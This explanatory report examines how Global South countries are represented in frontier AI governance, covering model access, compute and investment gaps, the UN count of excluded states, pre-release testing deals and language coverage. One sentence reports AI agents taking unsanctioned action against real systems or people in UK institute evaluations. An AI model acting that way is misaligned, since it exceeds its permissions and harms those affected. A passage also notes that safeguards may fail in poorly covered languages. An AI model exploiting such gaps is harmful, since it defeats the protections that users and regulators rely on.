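# The Global South in frontier AI governance: representation, parliamentary networks and access to AI's benefits

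## Frontier AI, the Global South and the bodies that make the rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, while people in almost every country use them or are affected by their use. The rules for them come from the companies themselves, the governments that host those companies, the European Union, and some international bodies in which rich states have most of the influence. Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have little part in building the models or making the rules.

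### What a frontier model is, and who builds it

A general-purpose model performs many kinds of task, such as drafting text, writing software and reading charts, whereas a narrow one might only play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose models, so a model stops qualifying as better ones arrive. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and California set one in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Estimates suggest that neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada exceeds it. But the threshold measures only the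 computation used in training, so a developer with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model below it.

Training and running an AI model requires compute, the field's word for specialised chips, software and data centres. Cai and Guan (2026) report in *The Differentiated Global South* that the United States has more than 4,400 data centres and all of Africa has about 260. These figures are a rough proxy for compute, since many data centres have no chips suitable for training AI. Money is just as concentrated. Cai and Guan cite Stanford University's estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

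The leading models in late 2026 are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places on 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also the best open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify it.

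The size of the lag depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts 93 days between the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached Kimi's score and 3 December. Companies may have had such models privately for longer, so three months is closer to a minimum. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) includes an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as American restrictions on chips and on copying from American models take effect.

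### Reaching a model from Nairobi

Most people in Nairobi use frontier AI through an app, perhaps with a subscription. OpenAI launched its cheap ChatGPT Go plan in Kenya in October 2025 at about $5 a month, a quarter of the price of its Plus plan, according to HapaKenya's *OpenAI launches affordable ChatGPT Go plan in Africa* (2025). Kenya already ranked first in the world for ChatGPT adoption, at 42.1% of internet users in the age group covered, according to survey data that HapaKenya cited. But a cheap plan doesn't necessarily include the best model. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Neon in its app to subscribers on the Pro and Ultra plans.

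A software developer would more likely use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, with the customer paying by volume. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists a price of $3 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) sent to the model and $15 per million it returns. These charges add up on long tasks. In tests that took Neon about 21 minutes each at its highest setting, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $6.44 per task, more than the price of a month of ChatGPT Go in Kenya.

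Payment can be an obstacle too, and a Kenyan service called Fikra API set out to address this in July 2026. *Kenya's Fikra API brings AI inference to African developers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the service sells developers access to AI models, with built-in payment through the mobile-money system M-Pesa.

Subscriptions and APIs are forms of structured access, in which outsiders use a model that stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, raise the price or close an account. It also chooses which countries to serve. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API and warns that it may block accounts used from anywhere else. The list includes Kenya, Rwanda, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.

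Downloading an open-weight model avoids that dependence, and nobody can recall the copy afterwards, but running it creates a new dependence on hardware. Willison (2025) reported that the developer Awni Hannun ran an earlier Kimi model on two high-end Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model file was 658 gigabytes, and the two machines together produced about 15 tokens a second. One patient user could tolerate that speed, but it is far too slow for a hospital network. A Kenyan firm with many customers would have to rent servers, quite possibly abroad, or pay a company that already hosts the model.

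The same permanence worries security officials because frontier models are dual use. A model that helps a laboratory study a pathogen might also help someone turn it into a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Similar concerns were also behind the access disputes of 2026.

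### Global South, developing country, Global AI Majority

"Developing country" has no single legal definition. The World Bank sorts economies by income per head, while members of the World Trade Organization decide for themselves whether to claim the status. "Global South" usually refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, more as a political grouping than a geographic one. In the context of AI, Cai and Guan use the term for countries outside the core of the AI supply chain and of rule-making, though the capabilities of these countries differ enormously.

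The newer term "Global AI Majority" comes from work on access and participation. In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) use it for the population of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe, which they describe as largely excluded from developing and governing AI. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use "Global Majority" instead and define it by socioeconomic marginalisation and a history of racialisation. Their grouping excludes Eastern Europe but includes the Caribbean and Oceania.

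China is the hardest country to classify under these labels. It presents itself in diplomacy as a developing country and part of the Global South, but it is also one of the two main centres of AI development, and Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception. American companies refuse to serve users in China, so a state can make rules and still be shut out of the leading models.

India fits the Global South label by income and geography. It also has a huge domestic market, its own digital public infrastructure and enough diplomatic influence to have hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. Cai and Guan group it with Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as states that seek technological and regulatory autonomy. The Emirates fit the label less well, because they are rich and build their own AI models. Cai and Guan count them in the Global South, but the regions that Adan and colleagues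 name do not include the Gulf.

Rwanda comes closest to what most people picture when they hear "Global South": it is small, poor and has no frontier company. It still takes part in AI governance. Okolo and Raji list it among 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. It also nominated an expert to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, as did Kenya, Nigeria, India, China and the United Arab Emirates. Using one label for both Rwanda and India is a practical problem because India can bargain with a frontier company over access to its market, while Rwanda mostly cannot, at least not alone.

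Schwab and colleagues define "AI middle powers" as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some leverage over how companies sell and deploy models, through market size, regional influence or active legislation. The definition ignores development status, so it puts Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile in the same category as the European Union. Each must govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax. This grouping is more useful for questions of legal power than one based on development status, though it hides the difference in resources between the EU and Kenya.

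### What governing frontier AI consists of

Norm-setting means creating the shared principles, standards, commitments and laws that governments and the public then expect developers and states to follow. For frontier AI, much of this starts inside the companies. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically make if-then promises. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability at, say, cyberattacks, the company will add certain protections. Most of these promises remain voluntary, so the company that made them can rewrite them.

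Governments check some of this through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and failures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But finding a fault does not mean an institute can stop a release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its results.

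Technical standards set out details such as how to run a test, what to document and how to manage a risk. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them.

National and regional governments can make binding rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. Elsewhere, most provisions are not binding. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI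 providers in the sample, but these drafts have no legal force.

Whether European law protects a user in Nairobi is disputed. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork for European customers only. The opposing argument is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would carry its protections everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would be expensive. This second argument seems stronger for safeguards built into a model during training than for disclosure, incident reports and a right to complain, which a company can easily confine to Europe.

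Export controls are a state's legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and a state can impose them without the agreement of the countries they affect. In AI they have mainly concerned chips. In late 2026 the US Department of Commerce also tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese entities. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases as a result. Such a delay would also affect any country that relies on Chinese open-weight models.

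With few exceptions, international agreements have the least legal force, since most are declarations or principles. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

### The bodies, and which of them can bind anyone

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 that became an early intergovernmental standard. The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, produced principles and a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced systems through its 2023 Hiroshima Process. The AI summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and produce declarations and pledges. They were held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.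 Government testing bodies compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. The United Nations General Assembly, which includes nearly every state, decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024.

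None of these texts binds a frontier company. The OECD can adopt binding decisions, but it issued its AI principles as a recommendation. General Assembly resolutions on AI are also recommendations; the Security Council is the UN organ that can impose obligations on all members. The African Union's strategy is non-binding guidance, though Okolo and Raji see it as groundwork for a binding regional instrument. Such an instrument would be a treaty, and it would bind the African states that ratified it before it bound any company in California.

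Binding power over frontier developers therefore belongs to the states and the one regional union that can fine them, close a market to them or cut off their chips. Developers in turn bind their users by contract, sometimes across borders. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) was a response to companies from places such as China that had been accessing its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Under such terms, a Chinese-owned firm in Nairobi can lose a service that a Kenyan-owned firm in the same city keeps, and no Kenyan authority has any part in the decision.

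## Which countries are left out, and why

The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that the United Nations formed in October 2023, chose seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which governments had joined each one. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that seven countries had joined all seven and 118 had joined none. The other 68 of the UN's 193 member states had joined at least one but not all. The figures 7 and 118 often come up in debates about who makes the rules for AI.

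### The seven initiatives

The sample consisted of:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes India, Brazil and South Africa (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024);
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum (2022);
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
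- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024).

The G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were the only countries party to all seven items in the sample. No other country could have been, because one item is a statement by G7 ministers. Two countries were party to the other six. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would have been party to every item, and the number party to none would still have been 118.

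Most of the 68 countries in between had joined only one or two initiatives. Twenty-one had joined one, 23 had joined two, and the other 24 had joined three to six.

Absence was most common in Africa, where 48 of 54 countries had joined none of the initiatives. In the UN's other regional groups, the figures were 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of 29 in the Western European and other states group. The advisory body counted a country as a participant only if its own government had taken part, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

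The sample leaves out three texts that nearly every state had a part in. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has 194 member states and adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on helping countries build AI capacity. If the advisory body had included any of these, the count of 118 excluded countries would have dropped to almost zero. The figure therefore describes exclusion from the smaller forums, where rich countries have most of the seats, and not from all international texts on AI. The advisory body was also arguing for new UN institutions, and leaving UN texts out of the sample helps that argument.

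The advisory body's count would leave out much of the change since 2024. In April 2025 a summit in Rwanda produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed, according to Okolo and Raji. The advisory body's method excludes regional agreements, so the declaration would not have raised any country's score. The count would also exclude the scientific panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly created in August 2025, because they belong to the UN.

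Five Latin American states, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, the only treaty connected with the sample. Okolo and Raji report that 16 countries had signed it as of July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority. The five states score a point in the 2024 count for taking part in the drafting, but a count of signatures a year later would have given them none.

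### Four meanings of inclusion

The inclusion gap is the difference between how far AI rules affect a country and how far it can shape them. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, points out that developing countries supply the AI industry with content moderators and minerals but have little say in its governance. Counting signatures is a poor way to measure that gap, since a government can sign a text that it had no part in writing. People who call for inclusion may have any of four things in mind:

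- membership, when a government is formally party to an organisation or a text;
- presence in the room, when its officials attend the meetings;
- power to change a text, when its objections or its wording can alter what the others sign;
- ability to check a developer's claims, when its own specialists, or others it trusts, can test a model and examine the evidence behind a safety statement.

A country can join an AI governance initiative without having influenced its text, as Egypt did. In 2021 it became the first Arab and African country to endorse the OECD's AI principles, as Cai and Guan note, but the OECD had adopted them two years earlier. Endorsing them was enough to keep Egypt out of the 118 countries counted as left out.

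The five Latin American states that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention could argue for changes, and may well have won some, but ministers from the Council's own member states decided whether to adopt the text. Okolo and Raji argue that real inclusion would mean helping to initiate agreements, rather than attending on the sidelines or signing after others have finished drafting.

Every state can propose wording and vote on it in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries can shape the text of resolutions, but these are only recommendations. According to Cai and Guan, developing countries have the most say where decisions have the widest legitimacy but the least force, and the least say in technical standards bodies, export control arrangements and bilateral technology agreements. A standards committee may be formally open to them, but influence there requires engineers who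 can attend for years and draft clauses.

Voting in an international body or signing a declaration does not give a government the means to check a developer's claims. Suppose a company tells the Rwandan government that its new model refuses to write election disinformation in Kinyarwanda. After release, an official could open an account and try some prompts, but a serious test would need people who know both the language and the ways users get around safeguards, a budget for many thousands of requests, and the company's own test results. Testing before release would also need the company's consent. Rwanda has hosted a continental AI summit and nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report, but neither obliges a company to hand over anything. Kenya belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but membership alone does not give its staff access to unreleased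 models.

This problem has already arisen in Kenyan politics. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had removed an account that a single actor was using to produce Kenyan political content at scale. The evidence came from Anthropic's own misuse report, and a Kenyan regulator would have no easy way to find out how many similar accounts the company had missed.

Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion should rest on capability rather than on seats in governance bodies. By capability they mean being able to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power. Their institute is at Fudan University in Shanghai, and this emphasis fits China's diplomacy, which offers developing countries capacity-building. Singapore still gives the argument some support. It has a small market and no frontier developer, but it launched the AI Verify testing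 framework in 2022 and now brokers AI rules in Southeast Asia. However, a government that can find a fault in a model must still rely on others to act on it if it has no seat in any governance body. Countries need both capability and seats, and the causes of exclusion affect the two differently.

### Compute

Published estimates of Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity range from 0.6% to 2%, largely because they cover different kinds of data centre. The lower figure is a share of total capacity, measured by the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. It comes from a February 2026 Africa Data Centres Association study, reported by ITWeb, that found 360 megawatts of active capacity in Africa. Kapitalis' *Data centers* (2026) adds that current and planned projects would more than triple that total, to about 1.2 gigawatts, without raising Africa's share, because the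 United States, Europe and Asia are building too.

The higher figure is older and covers only co-location centres, which rent space to many customers. ADCA (2024), an earlier publication from the same association, put Africa at under 2% of the world's co-location supply in mid-2023, with more than half of that in South Africa. This measure leaves out the huge sites that technology companies build for their own use, most of which are outside Africa, so Africa's share looks larger. Much of the difference between 2% and 0.6% therefore probably comes from what each figure counts, rather than from a fall in Africa's share.

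For frontier AI, the most relevant measure is the share of computing power suited to AI. THISDAY's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) reports an industry speaker's estimate that Africa has about 0.2% of global AI compute and 0.3% of public cloud use. The 0.6% figure is better documented than this one person's estimate, but it probably overstates Africa's position in AI.

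Counts of data centres are the least useful measure. Nairametrics' *Top 15 African countries with the most data centres in 2026* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund count of about 160 facilities in Sub-Saharan Africa, or 5.5% of the world's total. That would make the world total about 2,900, but the directory that Cai and Guan used lists more than 4,400 in the United States alone. Such counts also ignore size, so a small facility in Zambia counts the same as a vast campus in Virginia.

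Income separates countries at least as sharply as region does. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of global co-location capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. China and India strongly affect any average for developing countries. Without those two, middle-income countries have 48% of the world's population but 1% of the capacity of the 500 most powerful supercomputers.

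Africa's electricity supply explains much of this. Kapitalis reports that power has overtaken fibre-optic connections as the main obstacle to new data centres, with transmission losses of up to 25% in some cities. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) links the suspension of a flagship Kenyan project to the grid's inability to supply enough power for such plans. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, says investors also look for fibre networks, land, finance and predictable rules. A shortage of data centres is only part of the problem, however. Outside South Africa, according to Kapitalis, customers use only about a third of the available capacity, because operators built ahead of demand from cloud and AI companies.

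A lack of compute keeps a country out of rule-making mostly indirectly. Without large AI clusters, a country is unlikely to have a frontier developer, and without a developer it has no company to license and few engineers who have worked on frontier models. It also depends on others to store its data. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, warns that foreign servers hold much of the continent's sensitive public data. But the World Bank notes that compute is easy to trade across borders. A ministry that wants to test a released model can rent what it needs, so the shortage explains the lack of African frontier companies better than the lack of African testers.

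### Companies, capital and specialists

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI worldwide in 2025, according to the Stanford figures that Cai and Guan cite. The United States received 83% of it. The United Kingdom, in third place behind China, received $5.9 billion, and all the countries outside the top three shared about $40 billion. Private investment figures understate China's AI effort because the state pays for much of it. UNCTAD cites an estimate of $210 billion in Chinese state-backed support for AI-related firms over a decade.

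Public programmes elsewhere are far smaller. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and Ghana plans to spend $250 million on a national AI centre. Rwanda signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation for a $7.5 million hub. These sums can pay for useful applications in health or farming, but not for a frontier model.

Markets further down the supply chain are concentrated too. UNCTAD reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the global cloud market, and that Nvidia had 90% of the graphics processor market in the third quarter of 2024. Cai and Guan add that companies built more than 90% of the significant AI models of 2025, and that fewer than ten of those models came from outside the United States and China, according to Stanford's regional statistics.

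This concentration gives a few companies influence over rules as well as products. Developers have to decide how to test for dangerous abilities before any law requires them to. A developer puts its method into its own safety framework, other companies copy it, and a standards committee looking for existing practice finds that method. Industry bodies can speed this up. The Frontier Model Forum, in which developers share safety research and identify best practices, has only a handful of large companies as members. UNCTAD found that even broader industry groups have at most a few hundred members, mainly from developed countries, and that only large companies can afford to take part in many forums at once.

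A government's bargaining power with technology companies grows with the size of its market. UNCTAD argues that these companies have reasons to cooperate with governments in large markets and less need to do so with those in small ones. If India threatens to restrict a product, the company could lose hundreds of millions of potential users, but it would risk losing far fewer if Rwanda, where about 32% of people are online, made the same threat.

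AI specialists tend to go where the companies are. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share. Ministries everywhere have trouble competing with company salaries, especially those with small budgets. UNCTAD reports that 70% of North American graduates with doctorates in AI-related fields went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Corporate researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic AI papers in 2023, so much of what they learn stays private, and a regulator in Accra can't catch up by reading journals alone.

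Some countries also attract AI talent. Cai and Guan report that India is changing from a net exporter of AI talent to a net importer, and that the concentration of AI talent in the United Arab Emirates grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025. Both have money or a large domestic industry to draw people in, which most countries that lose researchers lack.

### Testing by private agreement

A few governments know more about frontier models than the rest because developers let those governments' institutes test them early. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK's institute has also tested models before release by arrangement with the companies. These arrangements are voluntary, and outside the EU, a government usually has no legal remedy if a company declines to work with it.

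An institute with early access to a model may get a version without the usual safeguards, so it can test what the model could do if someone later defeated them. Its staff can ask the company's engineers about odd results, and the company can still fix faults before release. Everyone else has to rely on what the company and the institute publish, and they may have good reason to withhold details of, for example, tests of the model's biological weapons capabilities. The need to protect such details is also one argument for keeping some forums small.

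Developers choose the same few partners for ordinary reasons. Their home government can regulate them, an institute with its own specialists can find faults they missed, and each additional tester takes staff time and adds a chance of a leak. These reasons can exclude a country such as Nigeria even if no developer wishes to. The gap grows with each round of testing, because the institutes involved gain methods and trained staff they can offer for the next model, while countries that have never tested one have little to offer.

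Countries outside the agreements are still exposed to whatever the tests miss. UNCTAD gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft systems worldwide in July 2024. Most of the governments affected had no part in checking the update. A flaw in a widely used AI model could spread in much the same way.

Who tests the models also affects what they are tested for. Cai and Guan argue that for many developing countries, questions about health services, farming, education and digital identity are more urgent than catastrophic risks from frontier models. Frontier risks still matter to these countries, since a cyberattack that uses a frontier model could hit a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in London. But American and British institutes are unlikely to spend much of their limited time testing whether a model gives safe advice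 to a Hausa-speaking health worker.

### Models and tests centred on English

Capital FM cites a 2025 study which found that AI models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, or about 2%. Just four, Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy, had consistent coverage. Newer models may well do better.

The cause is mostly a lack of data. Models learn from text, and there is far more English text online than Wolof or Luganda. Poor internet access makes this worse, because people who aren't online don't add any text. Okolo and Raji cite International Telecommunication Union figures of 37% internet use in Africa and 67% worldwide. Chido Dzinotyiwei, who runs the African language company Vambo AI, told Capital FM that understanding how people really speak has to be a design decision from the start. Developers have little commercial reason to make that decision for languages whose speakers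 are few or poor.

Poor language coverage also weakens safety testing. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered, and tests run only in English would miss this. Fluent speakers of that language are the obvious people to test it, but few of them work for the developers or the institutes with early access. A local university could do some of this testing on a released model without special permission, so language is one of the few areas where a developing country may be better placed than the developer to check a claim.

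English is also the working language of much of the field. Many of the top degree programmes in AI are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Okolo and Raji count the language of teaching as a separate barrier. Cai and Guan find that French-speaking Africa is much less visible than English-speaking Africa in the global discussion of AI. A delegate from Senegal may therefore have to negotiate technical text in a second or third language with the native English speakers who drafted it.

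### Small ministries and late strategies

All seven initiatives in the UN count had taken place by the end of May 2024. When the African Union adopted its continental strategy that July, only six African countries (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had a standalone national AI strategy, according to Capital FM. Kapitalis reports that 15 had one by February 2026. Most African governments therefore had no agreed national position while others were writing the early texts.

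A late national AI strategy doesn't fully explain why a country was absent. Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, before either had published a strategy, because the British government had invited them. Publishing a strategy earlier would not have won Ghana a place in the G7. Delegates can use a strategy to decide what to ask for, so lacking one affects a country's influence over an agreement's text more than its membership.

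*Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, covers the wider range of AI policies, including programmes, recommendations and voluntary commitments. Its database contains 734 policies up to 2024. The Global South's share of new policies rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, though adopting a policy at home doesn't give a country influence abroad. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for only 15 of the 734, compared with 131 for the United States, and just 4% of all entries are binding laws or agreements. The institute warns that gaps in its sources may distort these figures, especially where governments publish little.

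South Africa has more data centres than any other African country and a seat in the G20, but it has struggled to set a national AI policy. In April 2026 its government released a draft, then withdrew it after readers found citations that an AI system had invented. The draft had proposed an AI council, an ethics committee, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety research institute and an insurance fund. Cai and Guan judge that the country lacks the money, staff and technical conditions to run them all.

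Smaller states have fewer officials to do the same work. Those who follow AI may also be responsible for telecoms, data protection and cybercrime, while AI meetings take place at the UN, the OECD, summits, standards bodies and regional unions. Regional organisations can pool some of the effort, but they need staff and money from their members. Cai and Guan point out that the countries that most need collective action are the least able to pay for it. States can save time by borrowing rules or getting outside help. Costa Rica and Uruguay both had help with their AI strategies from the EU, UNESCO and a regional development bank. But a state that copies a foreign law wholesale risks taking on duties its regulator can't enforce.

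### How much developing countries differ

These causes affect some developing countries more than others. Cai and Guan sort countries by what a government is able to do and what it wants AI governance to achieve. They rate ability on three levels, based on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. The highest level is "medium-high", because no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all of these areas. They judge aims from strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. They then group countries into four types according to their combination of ability and aims.

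Development-first countries, which include most African Union members, treat AI mainly as a means to better farming, health and education. Rule-balancing countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, use non-binding regional guidance to avoid committing to American, European or Chinese rules. Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, have enough money, market size or diplomatic influence to pursue their own rules and infrastructure. External-embedding countries, including many Pacific and Caribbean states, rely on templates from international organisations or the EU.

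The figures below come from Cai and Guan, who combined sources from different years. The readiness rank is from the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of 195 governments, where a lower number is better.

| Country | Type | AI readiness rank | People online | Data centres | First national AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 35% | 19 | 2025 |
| Rwanda | Development-first | 74 | 32% | 3 | 2023 |
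| Malaysia | Rule-balancing | 38 | 98% | 115 | 2021 |
| Indonesia | Rule-balancing | 46 | 73% | 198 | 2020 |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 65% | 296 | 2018 |
| United Arab Emirates | Sovereignty-shaping | 19 | 100% | 57 | 2019 |
| Mexico | Sovereignty-shaping | 77 | 83% | 65 | 2018 |
| Uruguay | External-embedding | 55 | 92% | 10 | 2024 |
| Fiji | External-embedding | 108 | 75% | no figure | none yet |

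India has almost a hundred times as many data centres as Rwanda, but about a third of India's people are offline. The United Arab Emirates has a fifth as many data centres as India but ranks higher on readiness. Rwanda had a national AI policy two years before Kenya, which has a larger technology sector. A single ranking would hide these combinations, so Cai and Guan preferred to group countries by type.

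Cai and Guan's types work better as a description of strategies than as a measure of strength. They place Uruguay among the countries with the weakest base and Mexico among those with the strongest, although Uruguay ranks well above Mexico on readiness. Mexico's size and diplomatic reach can justify part of that difference, but its Congress has passed none of the more than 60 AI bills introduced since 2018. Cai and Guan acknowledge that they relied partly on estimates and examined only about 22 of the more than 150 economies in the Global South.

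Countries in different groups lack different things. India can change the wording of an international text and is building the means to test models, but it depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. Kenya has membership and presence but is short of compute, capital and people who can regulate AI. Fiji is influential in climate negotiations but takes part in AI governance mainly through the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation of small states. An extra seat at a summit would be worth more to Fiji than to India, but it would not enable either country to check a developer's claims.

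These differences also complicate any claim to speak for the Global South. India and Brazil have both used their positions in the G20 to press for AI rules that favour development. But they also want their own industries to win, and Cai and Guan warn that such states do not necessarily represent the South's common interests faithfully. For instance, India may want few restrictions on its own AI companies so that they can grow, while a small country that imports AI services may want stricter duties on all foreign suppliers, including Indian ones.

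## Arguments for and against a wider table

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* argues that governments hosting frontier developers gain from including countries with little compute and few AI specialists. Sumaya Nur Adan wrote the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI summit. She addressed it to policymakers in developed countries, so most of her reasons appeal to those countries' own interests.

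### Adan's argument

Adan starts with three reasons these policymakers prefer small forums. Small groups of similar countries can agree faster. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so, at least for now, those countries could remove much of it by agreeing among themselves. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread later, as she says the EU's data protection law and the OECD's global minimum tax did.

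Her case for inclusion has five premises:

1. AI capabilities spread over time, so most agreements will eventually fail unless many Global South countries take part.
2. Countries that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and a text written without them may contain terms they will refuse.
3. Excluded countries may join coalitions led by rivals, above all China.
4. Global South countries have expertise that the others lack.
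5. People whom the rules affect deserve a say in them.

She concludes that developed countries should include Global South countries in a substantial part of the early talks, but accepts that small groups sometimes need to meet alone.

The spread of capabilities shows only that these countries must join eventually. Adan's case for including them now also depends on the claim that early inclusion secures later commitment. The points about rivals, expertise and fairness are independent arguments, and fairness would matter even if including more countries made agreements no more effective.

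### The investment agreement

Adan bases the claim about commitment on two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She writes that both "seemingly faltered" because the major economies behind them shut other countries out, which created mistrust.

OECD governments began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1995. It would have limited their power to restrict foreign investors or treat them worse than domestic ones. The talks ended without a treaty in December 1998. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, mainly blames the OECD members themselves. The United States wanted to limit exceptions for cultural industries and for regional blocs such as the EU. The Europeans wanted to curb American sanctions laws that reached foreign companies, and to bind the American states as well as the federal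 government. Neither side expected to get much of what it wanted. In August 1997 someone leaked the draft on the internet, and campaign groups in many countries turned it into a political liability. France withdrew from the talks in October 1998.

Henderson had reasons to play down outsiders' complaints, since he had run the OECD's economics department and favoured freer investment, and a business group published his study. But Jackson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes much the same divisions among members. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also cites internal disagreement and opposition from civil society.

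Henderson rejects the argument that countries won't join an agreement they had no part in drafting. Mexico joined the world trade agreement of 1947 about forty years later, and countries that apply to join the EU accept all its existing law. These examples show that countries will accept rules they didn't write when membership is valuable enough. They are less encouraging for AI, where forty years is far too long to wait and no existing agreement offers newcomers anything as valuable as the European single market. Henderson also notes that eight non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, eventually took part as observers. They joined from September 1997, more than two years into the talks.

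Even on Henderson's account, exclusion did some damage. Businesses mainly wanted better treatment in countries outside the OECD, and they lost interest once it became clear that few of those countries would sign. According to Jackson, Canada and some EU members wanted to move the talks to the World Trade Organization (WTO) so that developing countries could take part fully. American negotiators refused because they expected the move to reopen settled points and add new disputes. When the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew from the talks, he called for new ones "in a framework including all the players, notably developing countries" (European Voice, 1998). His motives may have been mixed. Some observers believed France hoped developing countries would resist strong rights for investors, according to the trade news service SUNS (1998).

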